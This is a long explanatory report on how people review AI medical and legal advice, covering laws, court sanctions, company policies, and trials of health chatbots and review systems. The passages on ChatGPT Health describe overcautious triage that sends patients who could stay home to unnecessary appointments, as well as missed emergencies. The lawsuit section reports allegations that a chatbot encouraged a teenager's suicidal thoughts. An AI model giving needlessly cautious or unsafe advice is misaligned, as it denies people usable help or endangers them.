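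Under this law, the tired patient who asked about supplements would get no notice, because her doctor read the draft before sending it. The rule gives clinics a reason to have somebody read each message, which is better than sending it unread. But it sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read, and it removes the one piece of information that might prompt a patient to read more critically. Supporters can fairly reply that a notice on every message would soon be as easy to ignore as a chatbot's disclaimer, and might put patients off good advice.

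The European Union has a similar exception for published text. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. They needn't do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A European newspaper that edited a GPT-3 column as the Guardian did could now leave out the editor's note. Requiring both review and responsibility is stricter than requiring responsibility alone, but like the Californian law, the exception sets no standard for the review.

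Article 14 of the same Act sets more detailed rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's credit or help judges research the law. It would not cover a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on their output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training didn't stop the physicians in Pakistan from doing worse with flawed advice. Article 14 was also originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

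Courts have written more specific rules. Since May 2026, Florida has required filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports, and California's state bar and Texas have proposed similar duties. Under such a rule, signers know what to check, and anyone can later test whether they did. AB 3030 could likewise require the provider to check every dose against the patient's record, for example. A federal appeals court considered but declined to adopt a looser rule, under which lawyers would certify either that they hadn't used AI or that a human had checked the text. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign any such certificate and file false citations anyway.

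### What AI companies require of professionals

AI companies also put the duty to check on professionals. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers from providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in medicine, law, insurance and finance without human review.

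Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires businesses that use its models to give consumers legal, medical, insurance or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the content before it goes out, and to disclose that AI helped produce it. So a clinic could comply with AB 3030 without giving patients a notice, but still have to give them one under its contract with Anthropic. The policy's medical category excludes general wellness advice, such as advice on nutrition, so these requirements might not apply to the question about supplements.

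These policies have the same gap as the laws, because "appropriate involvement" and "review" can mean almost anything. The AI company usually can't tell whether a doctor read the answer that a clinic sent. The policies also seem inconsistent with the companies' own chatbots, which answer the public's medical and legal questions without a professional in between. One sensible reason for the difference is that a business presenting AI output as professional advice invites more trust than a chatbot does. A less flattering reason is that the contract moves responsibility to the business, although people harmed by direct advice have begun to sue the AI companies.

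### Who gets the blame

Holding one person responsible works best when that person can prevent the error. A lawyer with access to a legal database and enough time can check every citation in a brief, so it is fair to punish the lawyer for a fake one. US courts generally do this even if someone else added the citation. Thomson Reuters reports that a federal district court upheld a penalty against a lawyer named Millan, who had relied on citations from a contract attorney. The court said that a lawyer with "an empty head and a pure heart" is still responsible for the result.

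Responsibility can also make people hide errors. A Colorado lawyer realised before a hearing that his filing contained fake cases, said nothing to the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. The state suspended him. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware over legal fees, opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Courts have tried to counter this by being more lenient with lawyers who are candid. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

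The hardest cases involve people who sign a document late and have little control over what it says. An out-of-state lawyer often needs a local one to file a brief, and the local lawyer may see it only hours before the deadline. In one Delaware case, the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but penalised only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In *Withers v. Aberdeen*, by contrast, a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified and fined both the local lawyer and the out-of-state one, according to Covington's *Treat Generative AI Like a New Hire, Not an Expert* (2026).

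A doctor with forty drafts to approve is in a similar position to the local lawyer. The clinic decides how many messages the doctor must review and how much time to allow, but the doctor signs them. If only the doctor is liable, the clinic can save money by cutting review time while the doctor takes the blame for mistakes, a situation Elish called a moral crumple zone. The doctor can respond by reading more slowly, refusing to use the drafts, or adding a line to every message that tells the patient to book an appointment. Adding that line protects the doctor but makes good advice less useful.

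Holding the organisation liable would put pressure on the people who set the workload. Courts sometimes do this to law firms. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Illinois court ordering one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500 over a brief for Chicago's housing authority. In *Leiske*, by contrast, the lawyer paid $2,500 personally and the court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. If a policy and training are enough to protect a firm, it has good reason to provide both but much less reason to check whether its lawyers open the cases they cite.

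## What replaces the intermediary when AI advises people directly?

When an AI system advises people directly, the user has to do most of the intermediary's work. A large British trial suggests that users do it badly. Three AI models named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time when given the full description of a case, but people who consulted the same models named one only about a third of the time. The models date from 2024. Newer systems can be better at getting the facts from users, but there is still little evidence that those users make better decisions.

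The intermediary's six jobs end up in different hands:

| Job | Who or what does it in direct deployment |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | A second model or a filter, if the company runs one |
| Supplying context | The user, helped by any questions the model asks |
| Selecting which advice to use | The user |
| Explaining and answering questions | The model |
| Noticing when advice fails | The user |
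| Answering for harm | The company, if a court or regulator makes it |

Models explain well at any hour and can answer as many follow-up questions as the user has, but the intermediary's other five jobs are harder for them to do.

### What users leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in everyday scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose an action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

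The researchers randomly gave participants one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
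| Control group | More often than people using the models | No clear difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, but it still named one less than half the time. The models also made mistakes on their own, so even users who gave them every detail and followed every answer would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four out of ten cases.

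More of the models' knowledge was lost after they answered than before. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost because users gave too little information or the models misread their messages. At least another 34 points were lost because users left the relevant condition out of their final answers.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

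Users were also poor at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

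The participants weren't ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. A real patient has more reason to describe the symptoms fully and can report things that no written scenario contains, but may also be frightened or in pain. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but don't know whether real users will benefit. A model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss, and one that gives a single clear recommendation instead of a list of possibilities might reduce the second.

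Companies can't easily measure these losses without recruiting people. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

### Asking for what is missing

Like a doctor, a chatbot can ask for relevant facts instead of waiting for the user to volunteer them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares two chatbots built on the same language model. One had only minimal instructions, while the other had instructions to gather the user's medical background, explain what to expect at an appointment and build a list of questions for the clinician. In the Google Health app, 802 US adults held 866 conversations with one or the other.

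The chatbot with fuller instructions prepared people comprehensively for their appointments in 67.2% of completed sessions, compared with 50.6% for the other, according to clinicians who didn't know which one they were judging. Among users who answered a survey afterwards, 81.4% of those who used the first chatbot felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1% of those who used the other. So part of the problem in the Oxford trial may lie in how a company sets up its model rather than in what the model knows. But these users were going to see a clinician, who could correct any mistakes. The study didn't test whether someone with no appointment would make a better decision.

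*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues that compared what patients intended to do, and what they did, after using a symptom-assessment platform. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This is encouraging, but a change after using the platform doesn't show that it works better than a search engine, which the chatbots in the Oxford study failed to do.

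### How often an unchecked answer could do serious harm

A model can give dangerous advice even when it has all the facts. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers changed details to protect patients and added 1,000 variants of the cases.

Each case had a list of actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting steroids. There were 4,249 actions in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9, where 9 meant that leaving it out could do severe harm and 1 meant that taking it could do severe harm. An AI grader then compared each system's advice with the list. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it that way.

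The current results cover 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinicians' tools, which search medical references before answering, had the lowest rates, but most of the public uses the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or warning. Users are poorly equipped to notice omissions, since even doctors reviewing drafts tend to miss them.

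These rates describe what could happen if someone did only what the answer said. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But doctors wrote the questions and the researchers filled in missing details, while a patient asking about the same problem would probably leave out more. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians rated 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to patients' own questions as unsafe.

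A company can have a second model check the first one's answers before the user sees them. Wu and colleagues tried several versions of this, and it often made the advice safer. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work, presumably because different models make different mistakes. But the gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly chosen team could make the advice worse, just as a human reviewer can.

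It is also unclear how well AI systems can recognise harm without a human's list of right answers. The *No-Harm-Jury* paper cites work by Nasser in which different models' scores for the same answers barely agreed (0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The grader in the Stanford study agreed with physicians at about 0.80 on a similar scale, but it was given their ratings of each action. A filter on a public chatbot would not have such ratings, because it has to judge questions that no physician has seen.

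### Recognising an emergency

A doctor who reads a worrying message can phone the patient, but a chatbot can usually only tell the user to get help. The user's safety therefore depends heavily on whether the chatbot recognises that help is urgent.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

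In 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This widely publicized figure rests on only two conditions: a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood of someone with diabetes. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Across both tests, it missed 17%. The share of emergencies it would miss in real life depends on what users bring to it, so neither 52% nor 17% can be taken as that share.

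The asthma errors are still worrying. In one response, ChatGPT Health correctly identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Users with a dangerous condition that looks moderate are probably at the greatest risk when nobody else reads the answer.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation, because the chatbot had to pick a letter from A to D and couldn't ask questions. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models missed 8 of 48 emergencies (17%), all in the asthma case that came without test results. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies in the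 same versions.

When the six models could answer in their own words, the apparent miss rate rose to 50%. But every answer scored as a miss told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which counted as too slow. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, three models were right at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter, but 100% of the time when they didn't.

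So the 52% is weak evidence of how ChatGPT Health behaves in ordinary use, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Telling someone to get a same-day appointment, and to call an ambulance if breathing gets harder, may be decent advice. But it relies on the user to check for the warning signs and act on them, and the Oxford conversations give reason to doubt that everyone would.

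Which chatbot someone uses also makes a difference. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three systems on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each rate is based on only 50 answers, so the true rates could differ by several points.

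### Safeguards that don't depend on the model's answer

Some chatbots automatically show a crisis helpline when a user seems to be at risk of suicide, taking over a small but important part of a human reviewer's job. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health did this erratically. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the helpline banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

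They then looked at 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in four. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no specific method in mind than for patients who did, which is the reverse of what one would want.

The chatbot may still address the danger when the banner is missing. In the case with the blood tests, ChatGPT Health still told the patient to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as reasonable. But users can't easily allow for a safeguard that fails unpredictably, and a company that relies on one may overestimate how well its users are protected.

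### The cost of too much caution

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, but it would be useless. ChatGPT Health gave overcautious advice in 83 of 128 responses about problems that patients could safely watch at home, mostly by recommending a routine appointment. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

The chatbot recommended unnecessary care in 61 of 64 responses when it had only symptoms and history, but in 22 of 64 when it also had examination findings or test results. Most people who ask about a sore throat have no test results.

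Models also seem very cautious about mental health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gives results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which each answered 112 questions. None of the three missed any of the test's 28 emergencies, but they chose the right level of urgency only 42% to 46% of the time overall, apparently because they overestimated the urgency of many milder cases.

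Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms. Ten have an emergency, and 500 could safely stay at home. (These proportions are invented.) If the chatbot misses 17% of the emergencies and sends 65% of those who could stay at home to a doctor, it misses about two emergencies and causes 325 unnecessary appointments. At ten minutes each, the appointments take about 54 hours of doctors' time.

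If a more cautious version halved the number of missed emergencies but caused 100 more unnecessary appointments, it would add roughly 120 such appointments for each extra emergency it caught. Many people would consider that worthwhile, but less so where appointments are scarce, because someone with a real problem may wait longer for one. Users may also stop listening to a chatbot that tells them to see a doctor whatever they ask. The Oxford participants who used chatbots showed no clear sign of overreacting, since they didn't rate their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did.

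### What companies tell their models to do

Some AI companies publish rules for their models that are meant to balance frankness against caution. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for frank advice that fits the person's situation. It states that needless refusals and caveats have real downsides and are not a safe default. But Claude must always refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it gives it narrower instructions. By default, Claude also suggests professional help when users discuss personal struggles. Users can ask it to stop if there are no signs that they are in danger.

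In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to work carefully even when nobody will check the result, as a conscientious professional would. A model may need to be more careful than a person in the same position, according to Anthropic, because it often can't confirm who it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague, and because every copy of the model tends to make the same mistake. Shared mistakes matter a great deal for direct advice, since a model that underestimates asthma attacks endangers everyone who asks it about asthma, while a doctor with the same weakness endangers the patients of one practice.

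OpenAI took a slightly different approach in the first draft of its Model Spec, in May 2024. On medical, legal and financial questions, it wanted its models to give information without giving regulated advice, and to recommend a professional where appropriate. Models were not supposed to refuse to discuss these subjects, and in live conversations they were supposed to ask about anything significantly unclear instead of guessing.

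Information is hard to separate from advice. A chatbot that tells someone "these symptoms can mean a blood clot in the lung, which needs hospital treatment" has given only information, but the user's one sensible option is to go to hospital. The triage tests are also better evidence of what a company's models do than rules like these, which record what the company intends.

### Utah's prescription renewals

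Utah is testing whether AI can take over a whole medical decision, though doctors are still checking. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions. This was the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system could legally take part in that decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug.

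The programme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and the software refers uncertain cases to a physician. This first-phase review covers 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

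Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of every 100 requests, then, physicians would object to six or seven renewals that would have gone out without their review.

It's hard to know how serious these objections were. Some may have been about a dangerous drug and others about a minor preference, and two physicians might also disagree with each other on a few renewals in every hundred. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been inclined to agree with its product. The state has begun an independent review.

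The AI also has less context than a patient's regular doctor. It has a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but that record may not show a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy or a bad reaction to the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video or phone appointment, and that it record the reason if they refuse.

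The office argued that ordinary renewals often involve little more information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue without looking closely at each one, and Utah pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill from their own records. It conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a full medical history matters most for long-term conditions.

The office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. But the same memo calls for up-to-date laboratory results from patients taking certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. After criticism from members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that clinicians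 in charge of medical licensing in the state said the programme had blindsided them.

For some drugs, the proposed rules would use scheduled checks in place of a doctor who notices when a treatment fails. A patient on one of the blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the refill request to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review the treatment twice a year after that. People who ask an ordinary chatbot about a medicine don't get a schedule like this unless they arrange it themselves.

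### Who answers for the harm

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah office wants Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for prescription renewals, arguing that the company is in effect exercising a doctor's judgement.

Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI. Insurance provides money to pay an injured patient, and it may give the insurer a reason to examine the system's errors. But it does little for the patient if the terms of service block the claim.

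Companies that run general chatbots have no such agreement with a state. Courts may have to decide what these companies owe to people harmed by their chatbots' answers. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

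These are claims by two sides in a lawsuit, but if OpenAI's count is right, it shows a limit of referral as a safeguard. A person who had repeatedly urged a teenager to get help could have seen that he wasn't getting any, and told someone.

### Compared with what?

Whether direct advice is safe enough also depends on what people would do without it. In the Stanford study, doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. The rate for the worst system tested was a third lower, and the rate for the best was 92% lower.

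But the patients in those cases already had a doctor, so doing nothing wasn't the realistic alternative. A fairer comparison comes from the second half of the study, in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources, but still lower than many AI systems did alone.

The physicians would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 if they had kept their own plans and added everything it suggested to them. A patient whose doctor uses AI this way would therefore get better advice than from a chatbot alone, but few of the physicians used it so fully. When they consulted it, they sent fewer than two messages per case on average.

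Many people have no doctor to ask. The Utah office cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, because people also stop taking medicines when they forget, can't afford them or dislike the side effects. But waiting for a doctor is also dangerous for someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for six weeks.

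Suppose, again with invented figures, that people make a harmful decision 30% of the time with no advice, 15% of the time with a chatbot and 5% of the time with a doctor. Let d be the share of the chatbot's users who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and suppose the rest would have had no advice. The chatbot then reduces the number of harmful decisions if

0.30(1 − d) + 0.05d > 0.15

which is true when d is below 60%. If the chatbot improves until only 10% of its users make a harmful decision, the limit rises to 80%.

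We can't yet determine d from surveys. In the Gallup survey described earlier, 14% of recent users had skipped a provider visit because of AI's answers, but many of the others saw a doctor as well as using AI. Some people would otherwise have used a search engine, and the Oxford trial suggests that they gained nothing from the chatbots of 2024. The total also combines opposite effects on different groups. In this example, the chatbot halves the risk of a harmful decision for people who had nobody else to ask, but triples it for people who use it instead of seeing a doctor.

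## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

There is little evidence that any way of organising review catches more of an AI system's errors than the others. The best evidence is for asking reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. This makes them less likely to accept its mistakes, but also less likely to accept its good advice. Organisations that use other arrangements have mostly measured how often reviewers object to an answer and how much users like the service, neither of which shows how many errors the reviewers missed.

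| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees, and when | Cases per reviewer | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The case alone, then the AI's answer | Few | Acceptance of right and wrong advice |
| Checking everything quickly | Every answer, within minutes | Few | Reviewers' ratings, user satisfaction |
| Checking doubtful cases | Only questions the AI can't answer | Many | How often reviewers reply, user satisfaction |
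| Checking later | Every answer, hours after it goes out | More, because they can wait | How often reviewers correct answers |
| Checking a sample | A fraction of the answers | Almost unlimited | No published results |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who read the AI's answer first tend to use it as their starting point. If they have to record a decision before seeing the AI's answer, their opinion is independent, and every case where the two disagree deserves a second look.

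*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Some saw an AI tool's estimates from the start, while the others saw them only after recording a provisional decision. At least ten other radiologists had already labelled each image, and the researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of them had seen it.

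The radiologists who gave their judgement before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds after learning that it disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on those cases, which wastes much of the benefit of recording the disagreements.

This is evidence about errors, but it doesn't show that judging first improves the final decisions. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its estimates from the start were marginally more accurate than those who judged first, because the good advice they followed slightly outweighed the bad. The order made very little difference for findings that could threaten the dog's life.

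Whether it helps for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's finding depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that judging first leads reviewers to reject 10 more of every 100 wrong findings, but also 2 more of every 100 right ones. If 5% of 1,000 findings are wrong, reviewers correct 5 more errors but introduce 19 new ones. If 20% are wrong, they correct 20 more and introduce 16. At these rates, judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in six.

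Experiments with non-experts have given mixed results. Of three that Fogliato and colleagues review, one found that making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved predictions, one found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one found no difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores were similar whether physicians judged before or after seeing the AI's advice, but those who judged first scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

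Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may add less time than expected. The veterinary radiologists took no longer. The physicians in the other trial averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's output first, though that difference could be chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds. That delay is small for a ten-minute case but would matter much more for a message that takes two minutes.

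The AI's opinion also needs to be independent of the clinician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse. One remedy is to have the model list and rank possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, before the clinician shares theirs.

For drafted messages, a clinic could try a quicker version. Before seeing the draft, the doctor would read the patient's question, choose how urgent it is and note one thing the reply must mention. A doctor who had written "ask about pregnancy" would probably notice if the draft left that question out. But the experiments above used X-rays and written cases, so it is only a guess that this would work for patient messages.

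### Checking every answer within minutes

Alan, a French health insurer, lets its members put medical questions to a doctor by chat. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that offers to answer while a general practitioner (GP) supervises. The GP must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and can hide a message or take over at any time. When the conversation ends, the GP reads all of it and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

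The doctor's 15 minutes to rate a message start when Mo sends it, so the patient may well read it first. Mo typically replied within about 12 seconds and patients within about a minute, and Mo sent only about four messages per conversation, so many conversations could have finished before the first rating was due. The delay could matter for someone whom Mo had wrongly told not to worry about chest pain, though it may not for someone asking about a rash. g-AMIE instead holds back all advice until a doctor has approved it.

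*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week trial that offered Mo to about half of the patients in 926 eligible conversations. Patients offered Mo rated their conversations slightly more useful than the control group did (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and trusted the information about equally. Only a fifth of patients gave ratings.

The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid another three. They judged none of the 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. These ratings don't show how many errors the GPs missed, because a GP who overlooked a mistake would have rated the message as good. If the GPs noticed 90% of the bad messages, there were about 53. If they noticed only 34%, the catch rate in the CORA experiment, there were about 141.

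An independent doctor could have settled this by rereading a few hundred of the messages that the GPs approved. An outside check would also have been useful because Alan funded the study and employed most of its authors.

This arrangement also needs a doctor on duty whenever the chatbot is answering. Brodeur and colleagues describe similarly close supervision of another chatbot, Therabot, whose staff monitor everything it says and contact the patient if a response is inappropriate.

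### Checking only what the AI system can't answer

Reviewers can serve many more people if they see only the difficult questions. ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, who have a few weeks' initial training and visit families at home. It uses GPT-4 to answer from government guidelines and training manuals. If it can't find an answer there, it replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs. Once at least three give relevant replies, it combines them into a consensus answer.

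*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar et al., 2024) describes a 107-day trial in Rajasthan with 20 community health workers (ASHAs) and 15 nurse-midwives. The ASHAs sent the chatbot 1,612 clinical questions, and it referred 264 of them to the nurse-midwives. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 1,491. They reached a consensus on only 19 questions, after an average of about 59 hours. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

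The more serious weakness is that a confident wrong answer never reaches a nurse-midwife. Before the trial, field workers and other testers put 374 questions to the chatbot. It replied "I don't know" to 75, gave incomplete answers to 17 and wrong answers to 9. The escalation rule would have picked up all 75 of the harmless non-answers and none of the 26 flawed answers. The researchers corrected some of the causes before launch. If 3% of the 1,348 questions it answered in the trial still got a wrong answer, as in testing, that would be about 40 wrong answers that no nurse-midwife saw. (The project's staff did monitor the conversations.)

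One ASHA had accidentally given two babies each other's vaccines. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, which reassured her. She said she would otherwise have gone back to their homes repeatedly to check on them. The answer may have been right, but an experienced nurse might also have asked which vaccines they were and how the babies were doing.

When the chatbot asked whether an answer was helpful, 95.7% of the ASHAs' replies were yes. This measures satisfaction. Ramjee and colleagues found that the ASHAs trusted the chatbot partly because it told them when it couldn't answer. That trust is reasonable only if the chatbot is also more accurate when it does answer.

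Reviewers can only catch the errors that an escalation rule sends them. If the rule flags 30% of a system's wrong answers and reviewers fix 90% of those, they fix 27% overall. Escalating answers that seem doubtful or dangerous, as well as questions the system leaves unanswered, should catch more errors but would give reviewers more work. These nurse-midwives were already ignoring nearly four requests in five.

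### Correcting answers after people have read them

CataractBot answers questions from cataract patients and their relatives at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It replies within about nine seconds and marks the answer as unverified. It then sends the question and answer to the patient's surgeon, who has to say whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If it is, the bot tells the patient that an expert has verified it. If not, the bot tells the patient to wait for a correction. Questions about appointments and insurance go to a coordinator instead. If the first expert hasn't responded after three hours, the bot also asks a second one.

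Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, analysed 24 weeks of messages from 318 users. Experts approved 76% of the 1,797 answers they received and rejected 18%. Nearly half of the rejected answers were "I don't know", so experts rejected about 10% of the answers that gave information.

Not all of those rejected answers were wrong. Most corrections to medical answers added information, and only about 8% changed a fact, often because doctors had different preferences. One surgeon approved telling patients they could wash their hair ten days after surgery, while another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the chatbot's reference material, and it began to tell patients ten days, two weeks or "10-14 days". The rejection rate therefore partly measures how much the doctors disagreed, and it doesn't measure how many wrong answers they approved.

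Verification took an average of 160 minutes. A correction protects a patient only if it arrives before the patient acts, so the effective catch rate is

(share of errors that experts correct) × (share of recipients who read the correction in time)

If experts correct 90% of errors but half of the recipients have already acted by the time the correction arrives, the effective catch rate is 45%. A delay of nearly three hours hardly matters for a question about using a sewing machine next month, but it matters much more for someone who asks on the morning of surgery whether they can have coffee.

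Verifying answers later can still help future patients. A senior surgeon added selected corrections to the reference material, and the share of answers that experts judged accurate and complete rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. This is good evidence that the answers satisfied the experts more often over time, although the experts were partly judging their own earlier wording.

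Patients also valued the verification. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 55 people, reports that expert verification established users' trust. This finding doesn't show how many errors the verification caught.

### Checking a sample

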